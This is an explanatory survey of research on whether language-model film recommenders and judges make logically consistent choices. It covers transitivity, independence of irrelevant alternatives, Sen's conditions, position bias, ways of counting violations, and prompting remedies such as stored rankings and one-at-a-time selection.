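# Can prompting or fine-tuning make a language model's preferences logically consistent?

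## What consistency means and how violations are counted

A large language model (LLM) is a program, trained on very large amounts of text, that writes a reply to whatever text it receives. People increasingly use LLMs to make choices, such as which film to suggest or which search result to put first. An LLM recommender chooses or ranks items, such as films, for a described user, and an LLM judge decides which of two or more texts is better. Models in both roles contradict themselves. For example, a recommender may favour film A over film B, B over C, and C over A, or it may switch from A to B when a third film, which it does not pick, is added to the list. Researchers have proposed remedies that range from rewording the question to retraining the model. To judge a remedy, readers need to know which contradiction it targets and how the study counted violations.

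In this field, a language model "prefers" one film to another if it picks that film when asked to choose between the two. The word means more in philosophy, where the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* treats preferences as subjective comparative evaluations, which a language model may not have. A model's preferences are consistent if a single ranking of the options could have produced all of its answers.

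### Reading a preference off a model

*Implementing Rational Choice Functions with LLMs* (Karnysheva, Drescher and Klakow, 2025) describes a language model that chooses among options as a choice function, a rule that takes any menu and returns the option or options chosen from it. A menu is the set of options the model sees in one question. For example, a model might have to recommend something from four films to a user who rated *Blade Runner* and *The Silence of the Lambs* highly: *Alien*, *Casablanca*, *Fargo* and *Heat*. These four films make eleven menus of two or more: six pairs, four trios and the full set.

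A researcher can elicit that rule in several ways. Pairwise prompting asks the language model to choose between two films, and *LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) does the same with slates, the lists of items that a user sees together. A menu question offers three or more films and asks for one. Listwise prompting asks for a full ranking in a single reply, while pointwise prompting asks for a score for each film on its own. A researcher can also collect many pairwise answers and fit a Bradley–Terry model to them, which gives each film one score and makes its chance of winning a comparison depend on the difference between the two films' scores. *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026) ranks films this way.

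A study's format determines which contradictions it can detect. A single ranking cannot contain a cycle, and neither can four scores, because sorting them by size always gives a ranking. A Bradley–Terry ranking has no cycles either, even if the answers used to fit it do. Detecting a cycle requires separate questions about the pairs, and detecting an effect of added options requires comparing menus of different sizes.

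### The axioms

If a model prefers *Alien* to *Fargo* and *Fargo* to *Heat*, transitivity requires it to prefer *Alien* to *Heat*. If it picks *Heat* instead, the three answers form a cycle. Even careful comparisons can produce cycles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each holding a red, a green and a blue ball. Each box beats the next on one colour and ties with it on the other two, so the preferences form a cycle. A recommender that decides one pair on genre, the next on pace and the last on period could also produce a cycle.

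When a study allows ties, a model's preferences can violate transitivity without containing a cycle of strict preferences. Suppose the model treats *Alien* and *Fargo* as equal, and *Fargo* and *Heat* as equal, but prefers *Alien* to *Heat*. Transitivity fails because equality did not carry over. The classic example is a row of a thousand cups of coffee, each with one more grain of sugar than the last, where nobody can taste the difference between neighbours but everybody can taste it between the first and last cups. If the model must name a winner in every pair, its preferences are transitive exactly when they contain no cycles.

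Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) requires that the preference between two options, such as *Alien* and *Fargo*, stay the same when other options are added or removed. If the recommender picks *Alien* from {*Alien*, *Fargo*} and then picks *Fargo* from {*Alien*, *Fargo*, *Heat*}, it violates IIA. Picking *Heat* from the larger set would not violate it. *Measuring the Inconsistency of Large Language Models in Preferential Ranking* (Zhao, Wang and Peng, 2024) states the axiom for rankings, where it is stricter because adding a fourth option must not change the relative order of any of the original three, including those at the bottom.

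The economist Amartya Sen divided the same idea into two conditions. Contraction consistency, or Sen's alpha, requires that a model that chooses a film from a menu still choose it when other films are removed. If it chooses *Alien* from all four films, it must also choose *Alien* from *Alien*, *Fargo* and *Heat*. Expansion consistency, or Sen's beta, applies when a model can choose more than one film. If it chooses both *Alien* and *Fargo* from a menu, it must choose both or neither when other films are added.

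Sen himself thought that breaching these conditions is not always a mistake, since a menu can carry information. For example, if a menu gains three more horror films, the recommender may infer what the user is in the mood for. The standard reply, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Preferences*, is that alpha and beta apply only to menu changes that give the chooser no information about how desirable the options are. The same note expresses doubt that anyone can distinguish these changes from others without relying on conditions of the same type. The philosophy paper *Rational choice* argues that rationality requires neither alpha nor beta. A test on language models should therefore add only films that give the model no new information about the user.

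Order invariance, which some papers call commutativity, requires the same answer when the same films appear in a different order. The other axioms constrain a choice function, which takes an unordered set, but a language model receives an ordered list. If the model's answer depends on that order, it has no single choice function for those axioms to constrain, only a separate one for each way of listing the films. This dependence is common. *Evaluating Position Bias in Large Language Model Recommendations* (2025) finds that reversing the candidate list can substantially change the ranking.

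The independence axiom for lotteries concerns preferences between gambles and is distinct from IIA, though the shared word "independence" causes confusion. For any gambles L, M and N and any probability p above zero, the axiom states that L is better than M exactly when the mixture "L with probability p, otherwise N" is better than "M with probability p, otherwise N". For example, a recommender that prefers *Alien* to *Fargo* should prefer a coin-flip between *Alien* and *Heat* to a coin-flip between *Fargo* and *Heat*. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) tests this axiom along with completeness (having some verdict on every pair), transitivity and continuity. A chooser that satisfies all four can be represented as maximising expected utility.

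Neither axiom implies the other. Suppose a chooser grades every gamble by its worst possible outcome and ranks *Alien* above *Fargo* above *Heat*. Each gamble keeps its grade whatever else is on offer, so the chooser satisfies IIA. But it is indifferent between the two coin-flips just described, since both can end in *Heat*, so it violates lottery independence. Conversely, lottery independence compares gambles two at a time and does not restrict choices from a menu of three. An experiment that improves a model's "independence" on gambles is therefore not evidence about how decoys affect its choices from a list of films.

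### How the axioms constrain one another

If the model picks exactly one film from every menu and always gives the same answer to the same question, then alpha is the strongest of the menu conditions. In that case alpha also implies transitivity, which can be proved using three films.

Let the model pick *Alien* over *Fargo* and *Fargo* over *Heat*. Now offer all three.

1. If it picks *Fargo*, alpha requires *Fargo* to win against *Alien* alone, and it does not.
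2. If it picks *Heat*, alpha requires *Heat* to win against *Fargo* alone, and it does not.
3. So it picks *Alien*, and alpha then requires *Alien* to win against *Heat* alone, which is what transitivity demands.

Conversely, if the three pairwise answers form a cycle, any choice from the three-film menu violates alpha for at least one pair, because each film loses to one of the others. This is the practical side of an old objection to cycles, that they give a chooser no guidance when all the options are available at once.

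By contrast, transitive pairwise answers don't guarantee anything about choices from larger menus. A model can rank the four films transitively in its six pairwise answers and still pick *Fargo* from every larger menu that includes it. There are five larger menus, four trios and the full set, and 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 4 = 324 ways to choose from them. Given the pairwise ranking, only one of these ways satisfies alpha. A recommender nearly always works from menus of more than two, so a good transitivity score is weak evidence of how consistently it will choose in use.

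When the model chooses one film from each menu, IIA and alpha describe the same contradiction, one by adding a film and the other by removing one. Beta cannot then be violated, because it applies only when the model chooses two films from the same menu. Any reported beta violation therefore depends on the study's rule for counting several films as chosen. For example, Upadhyay's *Do LLM Recommenders Obey Preference Axioms?* reports beta violation rates of 4 to 6 percent among film recommenders, which can be interpreted only by knowing that rule.

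The rule for what counts as chosen can produce a violation even when a model's ranking stays fixed. Suppose a study asks for the best two films from each menu, and a model answers faithfully from the ranking *Alien*, *Casablanca*, *Fargo*, *Heat*. It names *Alien* and *Fargo* from the menu without *Casablanca*, and *Alien* and *Casablanca* from the full menu. The second answer includes *Alien* without *Fargo*, which breaks beta. *Rational choice* avoids this problem by counting an option as chosen if the chooser would be prepared to take it when allowed to take exactly one. A tester could approximate that definition by repeating a question and collecting every film the model ever picks, though a stray answer would then count as a choice.

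Karnysheva and colleagues discuss other ways a tie can arise. A model that scores films on a short integer scale must give some of them equal marks if there are more films than marks. A pairwise test can ask each question in both orders and treat conflicting answers as indifference. Under their formal definition of preference, one film is at least as good as another if the model picks it from *some* menu that contains both. As a side effect, the recommender that switched from *Alien* to *Fargo* when *Heat* appeared counts as indifferent between the two rather than as contradicting itself.

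### Counting violations

The simplest measure of intransitivity is the share of cyclic triples. A study takes every set of three films, looks at the three pairwise answers, and counts how many sets form a cycle. Two of the eight possible answer patterns are cycles, so a model that answers at random produces a cycle in 25 percent of triples. A study can also look at chains, the cases where the model put A over B and B over C, and count how often it then failed to put A over C. A model that answers at random fails half the time on this measure. The same answers give a higher failure rate here because a cyclic triple counts as three broken chains, while an ordinary triple counts as one sound chain.

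Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning with Logic*, extend the idea to larger sets. Their score s_tran(K) draws subsets of K items at random, up to 1,000 of them, and reports the share that contain no cycle:

s_tran(K) = (number of sampled K-item subsets without a cycle) ÷ (number of subsets sampled)

A score of 1 means that no sampled subset contained a cycle. The score falls as K grows because a smaller share of the possible answer patterns correspond to a ranking. K items form K(K−1)/2 pairs, each with two possible answers, which makes 2^(K(K−1)/2) patterns, of which only K! correspond to a ranking. The paper's text mistakenly gives the total as 2^K. The two formulas agree at K = 3, but at K = 5 the paper's formula gives 32 patterns, fewer than the 120 rankings they should include. With the correct count, answers chosen by coin flip are free of cycles in 6 of 8 cases for three items,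 24 of 64 for four, and 120 of 1,024, or about 12 percent, for five.

If the model has compared every pair, checking larger subsets reveals no new kind of failure, because any long cycle contains a three-item one. If A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A, then either answer on A against C completes a three-item cycle. But s_tran(5), which checks five items at a time, gives a higher failure rate than counting triples. Five items contain ten triples, of which at most five can be cyclic, so the share of triples that are cyclic is between a tenth and a half of the share of five-item subsets that fail. In Liu and colleagues' tests, GPT-3.5 scored 82.5 on s_tran(5) when judging the coherence of news summaries, which means that between about 2 and 9 percent of its triples were cyclic. The 82.5 has to be converted in this way before it can be compared with another study's cycle rate.

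The same paper defines two more scores. The commutativity score, s_comm, is the share of pairs on which the model picks the same item when the order of the two items in the prompt is swapped. The negation score, s_neg, is the share of questions on which the model reverses its answer when asked which item is worse instead of which is better. Random answers would score 50 percent on both, on average.

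Other scores have less clear baselines. Zhao and colleagues measure transitivity by how far pairwise relations among four options carry through to longer chains, and random answers score 59.4. For IIA, they delete the extra option from a model's ranking of four, compare the result with its ranking of three, and compute a similarity from the number of edits needed to turn one list into the other. They give no chance rate for this score. It measures how similar the two rankings are, so a score of 75 does not mean that the model broke the axiom a quarter of the time.

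Chance rates of violation for the menu axioms are high and depend on menu size. When a tester removes an unchosen film from a menu of three, a random chooser violates alpha half the time. The rate rises to two in three for a menu of four and eight in nine for a menu of ten. Adding a film to a pair produces an IIA violation only one time in three, because the random chooser sometimes picks the new film, which is allowed. Upadhyay reports far more alpha violations (37 to 65 percent) than transitivity violations (5 to 13 percent) and interprets the difference as a divide between pairwise and set-based choice, but a random chooser would also show some of this difference.

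All these counts treat an answer as fixed. But a model that samples its words can answer the same question differently on two occasions, so its preferences are more naturally described by the probability that it picks one film over another. Weak stochastic transitivity requires that if *Alien* beats *Fargo* at least half the time, and *Fargo* beats *Heat* at least half the time, then *Alien* beats *Heat* at least half the time. The moderate version requires the last probability to be at least as high as the smaller of the first two, and the strong version at least as high as the larger. *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* also checks film comparisons against the moderate and strong versions. At temperature 0, which minimizes randomness in sampling, the eight models in that study repeated their own answers 96 to 100 percent of the time on average, so treating their answers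 as fixed is nearly accurate.

### When position passes for preference

If a model always picks whichever film is listed first, its transitivity score depends on how the test presents the pairs. Suppose there are four films, numbered 1 to 4. If the test presents each pair once, with the lower number first, the model picks 1 over 2, 1 over 3, 2 over 3 and so on. These answers form a consistent ranking, so the model gets a perfect transitivity score. If the test randomizes the order within each pair, the model's choices are random too, and on average a quarter of its triples are cycles. If the test presents each pair in both orders and treats conflicting answers as ties, the model again scores as perfectly transitive, because every pair is a tie.

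| Test | Coin-flipper | Always picks first, fixed order | Always picks first, order shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triples that form a cycle | 25% | 0% | 25% |
| Five-film sets that contain a cycle | 88% | 0% | 88% |
| IIA violations, one film added to a pair | 33% | 0% | 33% |
| Alpha violations, one unchosen film removed from four | 67% | 0% | 67% |
| Pairs where swapping the order changes the choice | 50% | 100% | 100% |

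In the fixed-order column, only the last test detects the model's bias. A partial bias can also make a model look consistent. If a model has no view on the films and names the first-listed one with probability p, the chance of a cycle in a fixed-order test is p(1−p). At p = 0.9 that is 9 percent, which is within the range Upadhyay reports for transitivity.

This problem can affect the published scores. In Appendix A of Liu and colleagues, the procedure for building the comparison graph queries each pair once, with the lower-numbered item first, so a model that habitually picks the first item would pass. They report in Appendix G that they ran every pair in both orders, but they do not explain there how the second set of answers enters s_tran. In their event-ordering test, a model could similarly produce a perfect sequence by always answering "yes" when asked whether one event happens later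 than another. Zhao and colleagues collect both orders and find that the two sets of answers disagree, so they score transitivity on each set separately, which means each score still comes from a fixed order.

A transitivity score is hard to interpret without the commutativity score from the same test. As a judge of summaries, the open-source model Mistral-7B scored 95.1 on s_tran(5), among the best of the ten models that Liu and colleagues tested, but only 59.9 on commutativity. Swapping two summaries changed its verdict on about 40 percent of pairs. A commutativity score above 50 suggests that the texts had some influence, since a model that answered only by a fixed lean towards one position could not exceed 50 on average. But the 95.1 reflects both the texts and their positions, in unknown proportions.

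## How often models break the axioms, and whether the breaks are noise

Upadhyay tested four open models as film recommenders, using questions drawn from MovieLens-100K, a public collection of 100,000 film ratings. The models were Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-3.5-mini. They have roughly 4 to 8 billion parameters and date from 2024 or earlier, so they are small and old by current standards. All four violated every axiom. The table compares their violation rates with those of a random chooser.

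| Axiom | Upadhyay's violation rates | Random chooser |
|---|---|---|
| Transitivity | 5–13% | 25% of triples, or 50% of chains |
| IIA | 30–59% | 33% when one film joins a pair; 50% if the tester leaves out cases where the new film wins |
| Sen's alpha | 37–65% | 50% if the menu shrinks to two films, 67% if to three, 80% if to five |
| Sen's beta | 4–6% | Depends on the rule for choosing several films |

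The models violate transitivity between a tenth and half as often as random choice would. A model that violates alpha 37 percent of the time does better than chance at any menu size. A model that violates it 65 percent of the time does worse than chance if menus shrink to two films, about the same if they shrink to three, and better if they stay larger.

The highest IIA violation rate, 59 percent, is above both chance rates in the table. A model can contradict itself more often than random choice would if something systematic changes its answer, possibly the position of the options. Suppose a model always picks the second film listed. Given *Alien*, *Fargo*, it picks *Fargo*. If the tester adds *Heat* at the front, the model picks *Alien*, so it violates IIA every time even though it has no preference among the films. If the tester adds *Heat* at the end, the model still picks *Fargo* and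 never violates IIA.

Recommenders' preferences are less transitive when they compare slates than when they compare individual films. *LLM-as-a-Judge* reports transitivity scores for eight open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, on a scale where 1 is perfect. On slates from MovieLens-1M, a larger film dataset, scores ranged from 0.10 for Ministral-8B to 0.79 for Qwen2.5-14B. On news and music slates that often differed only in the order of their items, no model scored above 0.54. Models have little basis for choosing between slates with nearly the same contents, so random answers are more likely there than in a comparison of two films.

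### An inferior option added to the menu

The cleanest test of independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) comes from *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026), which asked twelve models to choose between investment portfolios. The models saw only each portfolio's expected return and standard deviation, a measure of risk. For example, one portfolio might have an expected return of 5 percent with a standard deviation of 10, and another 12 percent with a standard deviation of 20. The models had to answer with a single letter, without reasoning first. They included older models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, and newer ones, such as Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemma 4. Buchanan and Foster showed each menu in both orders and subtracted the effect of position.

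Most axioms held up well. Every model preferred a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk to one that was worse on both. Claude 4.5 Haiku kept to transitivity in 85.7 percent of chains and the other eleven models in 95.7 to 100 percent, where random answers would score 50. (The paper's text gives 95.7 as the lowest figure, which leaves out Haiku's row in the results table.)

For IIA, Buchanan and Foster added a third portfolio with a lower return and a higher risk than both of the others. This design meets the condition that an added option should carry no information, because the menu already states everything there is to know about the first two portfolios. They then measured how far the odds between those two moved:

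IIA index = 2 ÷ (1 + e^|D|)

Here D is the change in the log odds of choosing the first portfolio over the second. An index of 1 means the odds did not change, and an index of 0.5 means they changed by a factor of three. Llama 3.1 8B had the highest average, 0.920, which corresponds to a factor of about 1.2. GPT-4o averaged 0.301, a factor of about 5.6, and Gemma 4 averaged 0.122, a factor of about 15.

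A shift of this size often leaves the choice unchanged. If a model picks the first portfolio 95 percent of the time, cutting the odds by a factor of 5.6 lowers that to 77 percent, so the first portfolio is still the favourite. If the model starts at 60 percent, the same change lowers it to 21 percent and reverses the preference. The index therefore measures instability in the strength of a preference, so 0.301 does not mean a 70 percent violation rate and is not comparable to Upadhyay's 30 to 59 percent.

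Position bias is only weakly linked to IIA failures in Buchanan and Foster's results, with a correlation of about 0.24 between the two scores across all twelve models. They suggest that the bias causes the failures, since Gemma 4 scored worst on IIA and also put nearly all its probability on one position when both portfolios were identical. But Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite showed the same extreme bias and scored 0.802 on IIA.

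In the decoy effect known from consumer research, adding an option that is clearly worse than one of the originals but not the other draws people towards the one it resembles. Buchanan and Foster's third portfolio is worse than both originals, so it does not test for this effect. *Detecting Inconsistency in AI Agents*, part of the documentation for the choice-analysis package prefgraph, gives weaker evidence of outright reversals. It counts cases where a third option reversed a model's preference between two others, from 2 in an alert-handling task to 15 in a jobs task. These are raw counts, so they show that reversals happen but not how often.

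### Cycles in judges and in newer models

LLM judges produce cycles at different rates even on the same material. In *LFQA-HP-1M*, Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026) had three models compare long answers to questions and found transitivity violations of 4.7 percent for GPT-4o, 12.2 percent for Llama-4-Scout and 15.3 percent for Gemini-2.5-flash. They treat three answers as testable only if the first two comparisons form a chain, which is true of all cycles but only about a third of other triples. As shares of all triples, the rates are therefore roughly 1.6, 4.4 and 5.7 percent, compared with 25 percent for a judge choosing at random.

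Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, tested a wider range of models, twenty in all, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-5.4. They offered each model tasks in pairs and required it to begin the one it chose. Cycles were rarer in models that scored higher on a general capability index.

*Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) reports a less favourable result from a different test of transitivity. The study used "ladders" of seven statements, in which one desirable feature increases from each rung to the next, and compared every rung with 30 fixed statements from outside the ladder. A model that prefers rung 5 to rung 4, and rung 4 to an outside statement, should also prefer rung 5 to the outside statement. If it prefers the outside statement to rung 5, its answers form a cycle. With 100 ladders, each model produced 3,000 sequences of seven win rates, and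 a sequence passed if the win rate never fell from one rung to the next.

| Model | Sequences that passed, reasoning off | Sequences that passed, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

The largest of the three models did worse than the middle one in both conditions. This does not contradict the trend across Wang and colleagues' twenty models, because a trend can hold over a wide range even if two neighbouring models go against it.

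These pass rates make the models look more erratic than they are, because one small dip in any of the six steps fails the whole sequence. If the steps failed independently, a pass rate of 41.3 percent would mean a dip at about 14 percent of steps, and 25.3 percent would mean a dip at about 20 percent. The score can also overstate a model's consistency. Ajayi and colleagues showed each pair equally often in both orders, so if a model always chose the first statement, the statements on every rung would win exactly half the time and the model would pass every sequence. The ladders also depend on the judgement of other models, since Claude Opus 4.6 wrote them and GPT-5.5 decided which ones were in the right order.

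### Noise around a single ranking

A model that samples its answers can produce cycles even if one stable ranking lies behind them. In a random utility model, each option has a fixed score, and every time the chooser answers, it adds a random amount to each score and picks the higher total. The Bradley–Terry model is one version of this. Suppose *Alien* has a score of 2, *Fargo* 1 and *Heat* 0. Bradley–Terry then gives these probabilities:

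- *Alien* beats *Fargo*: 0.73
- *Fargo* beats *Heat*: 0.73
- *Alien* beats *Heat*: 0.88

If a researcher asks about each pair once, the answers form a cycle 12.7 percent of the time. That is close to the top of Upadhyay's range for transitivity, even though the scores are consistent. If the scores are twice as far apart, at 4, 2 and 0, the ranking stays the same but the preferences are stronger, and the cycle rate falls to 2.8 percent. This complicates Wang and colleagues' finding that cycles decline with capability. They sampled answers with some randomness and found that preferences also grow stronger with capability, so some of the decline could come from fewer stray answers rather than better-ordered preferences.

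One way to tell noise from a deeper contradiction is to test for strong stochastic transitivity, which here requires *Alien* to beat *Heat* with a probability of at least 0.73, the larger of the other two probabilities. Any model with fixed scores and independent noise of the same kind on each option meets this requirement, because a bigger gap in scores can only make the favourite win more often. If *Alien* beat *Heat* only 60 percent of the time, the probability would be 0.13 too low, and no choice of scores in such a model could explain the shortfall.

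Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, based a statistical test on this shortfall. They had seven open-weight models, of 7 to 35 billion parameters, compare every pair among 50 items many times. In two tasks, the models judged which of two jokes is funnier and which of two people a runaway car should hit. The other two tasks, comparing the populations of US cities and the half-lives of isotopes, had correct answers. For each model and task, Chawla and colleagues calculated the average shortfall across triples of items. They then simulated how large it would be if the model had one score per item and its probability of choosing one item over another rose with the gap between their scores, without assuming any particular form for that relationship.

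In nearly every combination of model and task, the real shortfalls were too large to be explained by random error around a single set of scores. In one cycle, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete. The researchers varied the wording of the question and the order and labels of the options, and the violations remained when they analysed each wording and order separately.

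### Several rankings, or one with uneven strength

Chawla and colleagues propose that each model holds several rankings, each consistent in itself, and draws on a different one from answer to answer. Such a mixture can produce a cycle in the same way as majority voting. Suppose a model uses three rankings equally often:

1. *Alien*, *Fargo*, *Heat*
2. *Fargo*, *Heat*, *Alien*
3. *Heat*, *Alien*, *Fargo*

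*Alien* is above *Fargo* in two of the three rankings, *Fargo* is above *Heat* in two, and *Heat* is above *Alien* in two. Each film therefore beats the next one two thirds of the time, so the probabilities themselves form a cycle. Chawla and colleagues fitted a mixture of Bradley–Terry models to their data, and it often predicted held-out answers better than a single Bradley–Terry model did.

This explanation does not cover all of the paper's own results. In eight of the 28 combinations of model and task, the fitted mixture put practically all its weight on one ranking, so something else must produce the violations there. Other possible causes that the paper cites from the literature are comparison on several dimensions at once and noise that is correlated between options. In the isotope task, the fit gave DeepSeek-R1 14B about four rankings and Qwen 2.5 14B about four and a half, even though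 half-lives have only one correct order. Conflicting values cannot explain these multiple rankings, but several rough ways of guessing might.

*Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea of several rankings more directly and found little support for it. The researchers asked five models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which of two moral violations was worse, and read the probability of each answer from the model's internal output instead of sampling answers. They compared all 21 pairs of seven moral principles at six levels of severity and in both orders, which gave 60 complete sets of probabilities across the five models.

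Of the 60 sets, 36 fitted a single ranking when the model only had to favor the higher-ranked option in each pair. If the model's preferences were random, about 0.24 percent of sets would fit. Only 8 sets fitted when the model had to choose the higher-ranked option with a probability of at least 0.9 in every pair. Only 13 fitted any mixture of rankings. The mixture that Chawla and colleagues fit is a special case of these mixtures, so the 47 sets that failed are evidence against it, at least for these models and questions.

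But the mixture test is also very sensitive to uneven confidence. Suppose a model prefers A to B with probability 0.99, B to C with 0.99, and A to C with 0.90. Its ranking is clear, but no mixture of rankings can produce those numbers, because any mixture that fits the first two would rank A above C at least 98 percent of the time. The same numbers violate strong stochastic transitivity. A model can therefore fail both tests because the strength of its preferences is erratic, even if its ranking is stable. This is a third possible explanation, alongside noise and multiple rankings, and it fits Buchanan and Foster's portfolio results, where the order of preference was stable but its strength was not.

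Research on willingness to pay supports the same conclusion. If a model says a person would pay $12 for one item and $8 for another, it should also say the person would pay $4 to exchange the second for the first. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, used checks of this type and concluded that no single utility function could faithfully summarise the answers.

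Uneven strength does not explain all of Wasson and colleagues' data. The other 24 sets did not fit a ranking even loosely, and sampling error cannot be the reason because the researchers read the probabilities directly. Swapping the two options also changed the ranking, or the pattern of violations, in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one set from Grok, physical harm went from the worst violation to the second least bad when the order changed.

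### What averaging removes

People often deal with inconsistent answers by asking each question several times and taking the majority answer. Whether this helps depends on what causes the cycles. The table compares the two film examples above: the single set of scores (2, 1 and 0) and the equal mixture of three rankings.

| Answers per pair | Cycles, one noisy ranking | Cycles, three rankings in equal parts |
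|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.7% | 33.3% |
| Majority of 3 | 5.7% | 42.4% |
| Majority of 25 | Under 0.01% | 88.1% |

Repetition removes almost all the cycles from the noisy ranking but makes them more frequent in the mixture, because the mixture's underlying probabilities are cyclic and a larger sample reflects them more accurately. The cycle rates that Jahan and colleagues report already include a small amount of repetition. They asked each question three times, at the setting that minimises randomness, and used the majority answer. Gemini-2.5-flash still broke transitivity in 15.3 percent of testable triples.

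Averaging a model's answers over both orders of the options cancels any constant bias towards the first option, which is why Buchanan and Foster mirrored their menus. But averaging can also create consistency that was not in the original answers. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's twelve sets of probabilities, four of the five models produced a clean ranking of moral principles, and the four rankings were nearly the same. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking did not match the ranking from any of the twelve sets.

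The same problem could arise when researchers average a model's preferences over the situations in which people use it. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) reports that preferences vary more with the surrounding task than with the wording of the prompt. Someone using a film recommender sees one answer, given in one context with the films in one order, and a ranking averaged over many contexts may not predict that answer.

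## Asking for a ranking, a score or a comparison

The easiest remedy is to change the question, since that requires no retraining. One common suggestion is to ask the model for a ranking instead of a single pick. The model can rank the whole catalogue once, and a program then reads every choice off the stored list, or the model can rank each menu afresh when a user sees it. Only the stored list guarantees that choices from different menus agree.

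### One stored list

Suppose a model ranks the catalogue for one user, and r(x) is the place of film x on that list, with 1 at the top. From any menu, the program recommends the film with the smallest r. Several axioms then hold automatically:

- **Transitivity:** if r(*Alien*) < r(*Fargo*) and r(*Fargo*) < r(*Heat*), then r(*Alien*) < r(*Heat*).
- **Alpha:** the film with the smallest number on a menu still has the smallest number after other films leave.
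- **IIA:** whether *Alien* goes above *Fargo* depends only on their two numbers, and adding *Heat* changes neither.
- **Order invariance:** the numbers stay the same however the menu lists the films.

The proof doesn't depend on the model's judgement. Even an alphabetical or shuffled list would pass every one of these tests, so a perfect consistency score for a stored list is no evidence that the recommendations suit the user.

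The guarantee also holds only while the list stays fixed. If the catalogue gains a film and the model ranks everything again, *Fargo* may move above *Alien*, which violates IIA across the two catalogues. Asking the model only where to insert the new film avoids this, because the other films stay in the same order. Position bias also remains a problem, because the model might have produced a different ranking if it had read the catalogue in a different order. The same bias then affects the choice from every menu, so the choices are consistent with one another but partly reflect the arbitrary order in which the films were listed.

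A large catalogue may not fit in one question, so the list would have to be built by combining the answers to many smaller questions. A stored list also ignores anything a menu reveals about the user, such as the mood suggested by three extra horror films. And because the list covers only choices between films, it doesn't make preferences between lotteries satisfy the independence axiom.

### A new ranking for each menu

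If the model ranks each menu separately, each ranking is free of cycles, but rankings of different menus can disagree. The model can rank *Alien* above *Fargo* in a menu of three films and below it in a menu of four. Asking for scores has the same weakness if the model scores all the films in one reply, because the other films in the menu can affect the score it gives *Alien*. Scoring each film in a separate question is a different remedy, because it removes the menu.

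Zhao and colleagues tested fresh rankings in 2024, with models that are now old. Instead of recommendations, each model ranked the four possible answers to each of 1,140 multiple-choice quiz questions. In one test, the researchers asked for the worst answer first and then reversed the list, which should give the original ranking. In their IIA test, they removed one answer and checked whether the other three stayed in the same order. The table shows both results, along with the share of pairwise verdicts that stayed the same when the two options swapped places.

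| Model | Pairwise verdicts unchanged by swapping | Full rankings unchanged when asked worst first | Similarity after removing a wrong answer | Similarity after removing the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 77% | 34% | 65–67 | 50 |
| Qwen-1.5-72B | 73% | 30% | 74–76 | 56 |
| Qwen-1.5-110B | 83% | 32% | 75–77 | 58 |
| GPT-3.5 | 73% | 28% | 70–72 | 63 |
| GPT-4o | 67% | 45% | 80–81 | 66 |

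Two random rankings of four answers would match about 4 percent of the time, so the models did far better than chance in the worst-first test, but more than half of the rankings still changed. The top answer was more stable than the full order, staying the same in 61 percent of cases for GPT-3.5 and 85 percent for GPT-4o.

The similarity scores from the IIA test are harder to interpret. The formula divides the number of edits by twice the length of the list, which suggests that an edit means inserting or deleting one item. If so, two random rankings of three items would score 67 on average, and Llama-3-70B did no better. GPT-4o's score of about 80 would mean that between 40 and 70 percent of its rankings were unchanged. A score of 50 would be below chance, which random answering can't explain. Either something systematic, possibly their position, reordered the answers, or the researchers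 computed the score differently.

Comparing the last two columns is safer. Removing the correct answer leaves three wrong ones, and a model that can identify the correct answer may rank the wrong ones almost arbitrarily. When the correct answer stays, it can rank first in both rankings. A model's ranking of films may also have a stable favourite and an unstable order below it, although Zhao and colleagues did not test that.

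Asking for a ranking instead of a single answer also changes which answer the model puts first. It lowered the accuracy of the top answer by 5 to 6 points in four of the five models and raised GPT-4o's by 5.6 points, so the top answer changed on at least 5 percent of questions in each model. Asking for scores instead of ranks gave accuracies within about two points of the ranking format.

No model was best in every format. GPT-4o was the most sensitive to order and the least transitive when it compared pairs, but it was the steadiest when it ranked. A model's consistency score on pairwise questions is therefore a poor guide to how it will behave when asked for a ranking.

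### One film at a time

*Evaluating Position Bias in Large Language Model Recommendations* proposes a prompting method for recommenders called RISE (Ranking via Iterative Selection). The model recommends one film at a time from a menu of 30, instead of ranking them all in one reply. After each recommendation, the program puts the film in the next place in the ranking, starting from the top, and removes it from the menu, until no films remain.

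The researchers tested RISE with Llama 3.3 70B on films from MovieLens-1M and on Amazon book ratings. They listed the same items in one order and then in reverse, and compared the two rankings with Kendall's tau:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) ÷ (all pairs)

When a menu of 30 films was reversed, about 27 percent of film pairs changed places in the ranking with an ordinary prompt, compared with about 16 percent with RISE. This corresponds to a rise in tau from 0.47 to 0.69. The gain was smaller for menus of ten films, where tau rose from 0.67 to 0.75. RISE improved consistency for both popular and obscure films.

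Asking for fewer picks per question seems to raise tau. With menus of 20 films, tau was 0.72 when the model chose one film at a time, 0.68 when it chose three and 0.61 when it chose five, against 0.55 when it ranked the whole menu in one reply. However, ranking a menu of 30 one pick at a time takes about 30 replies instead of one.

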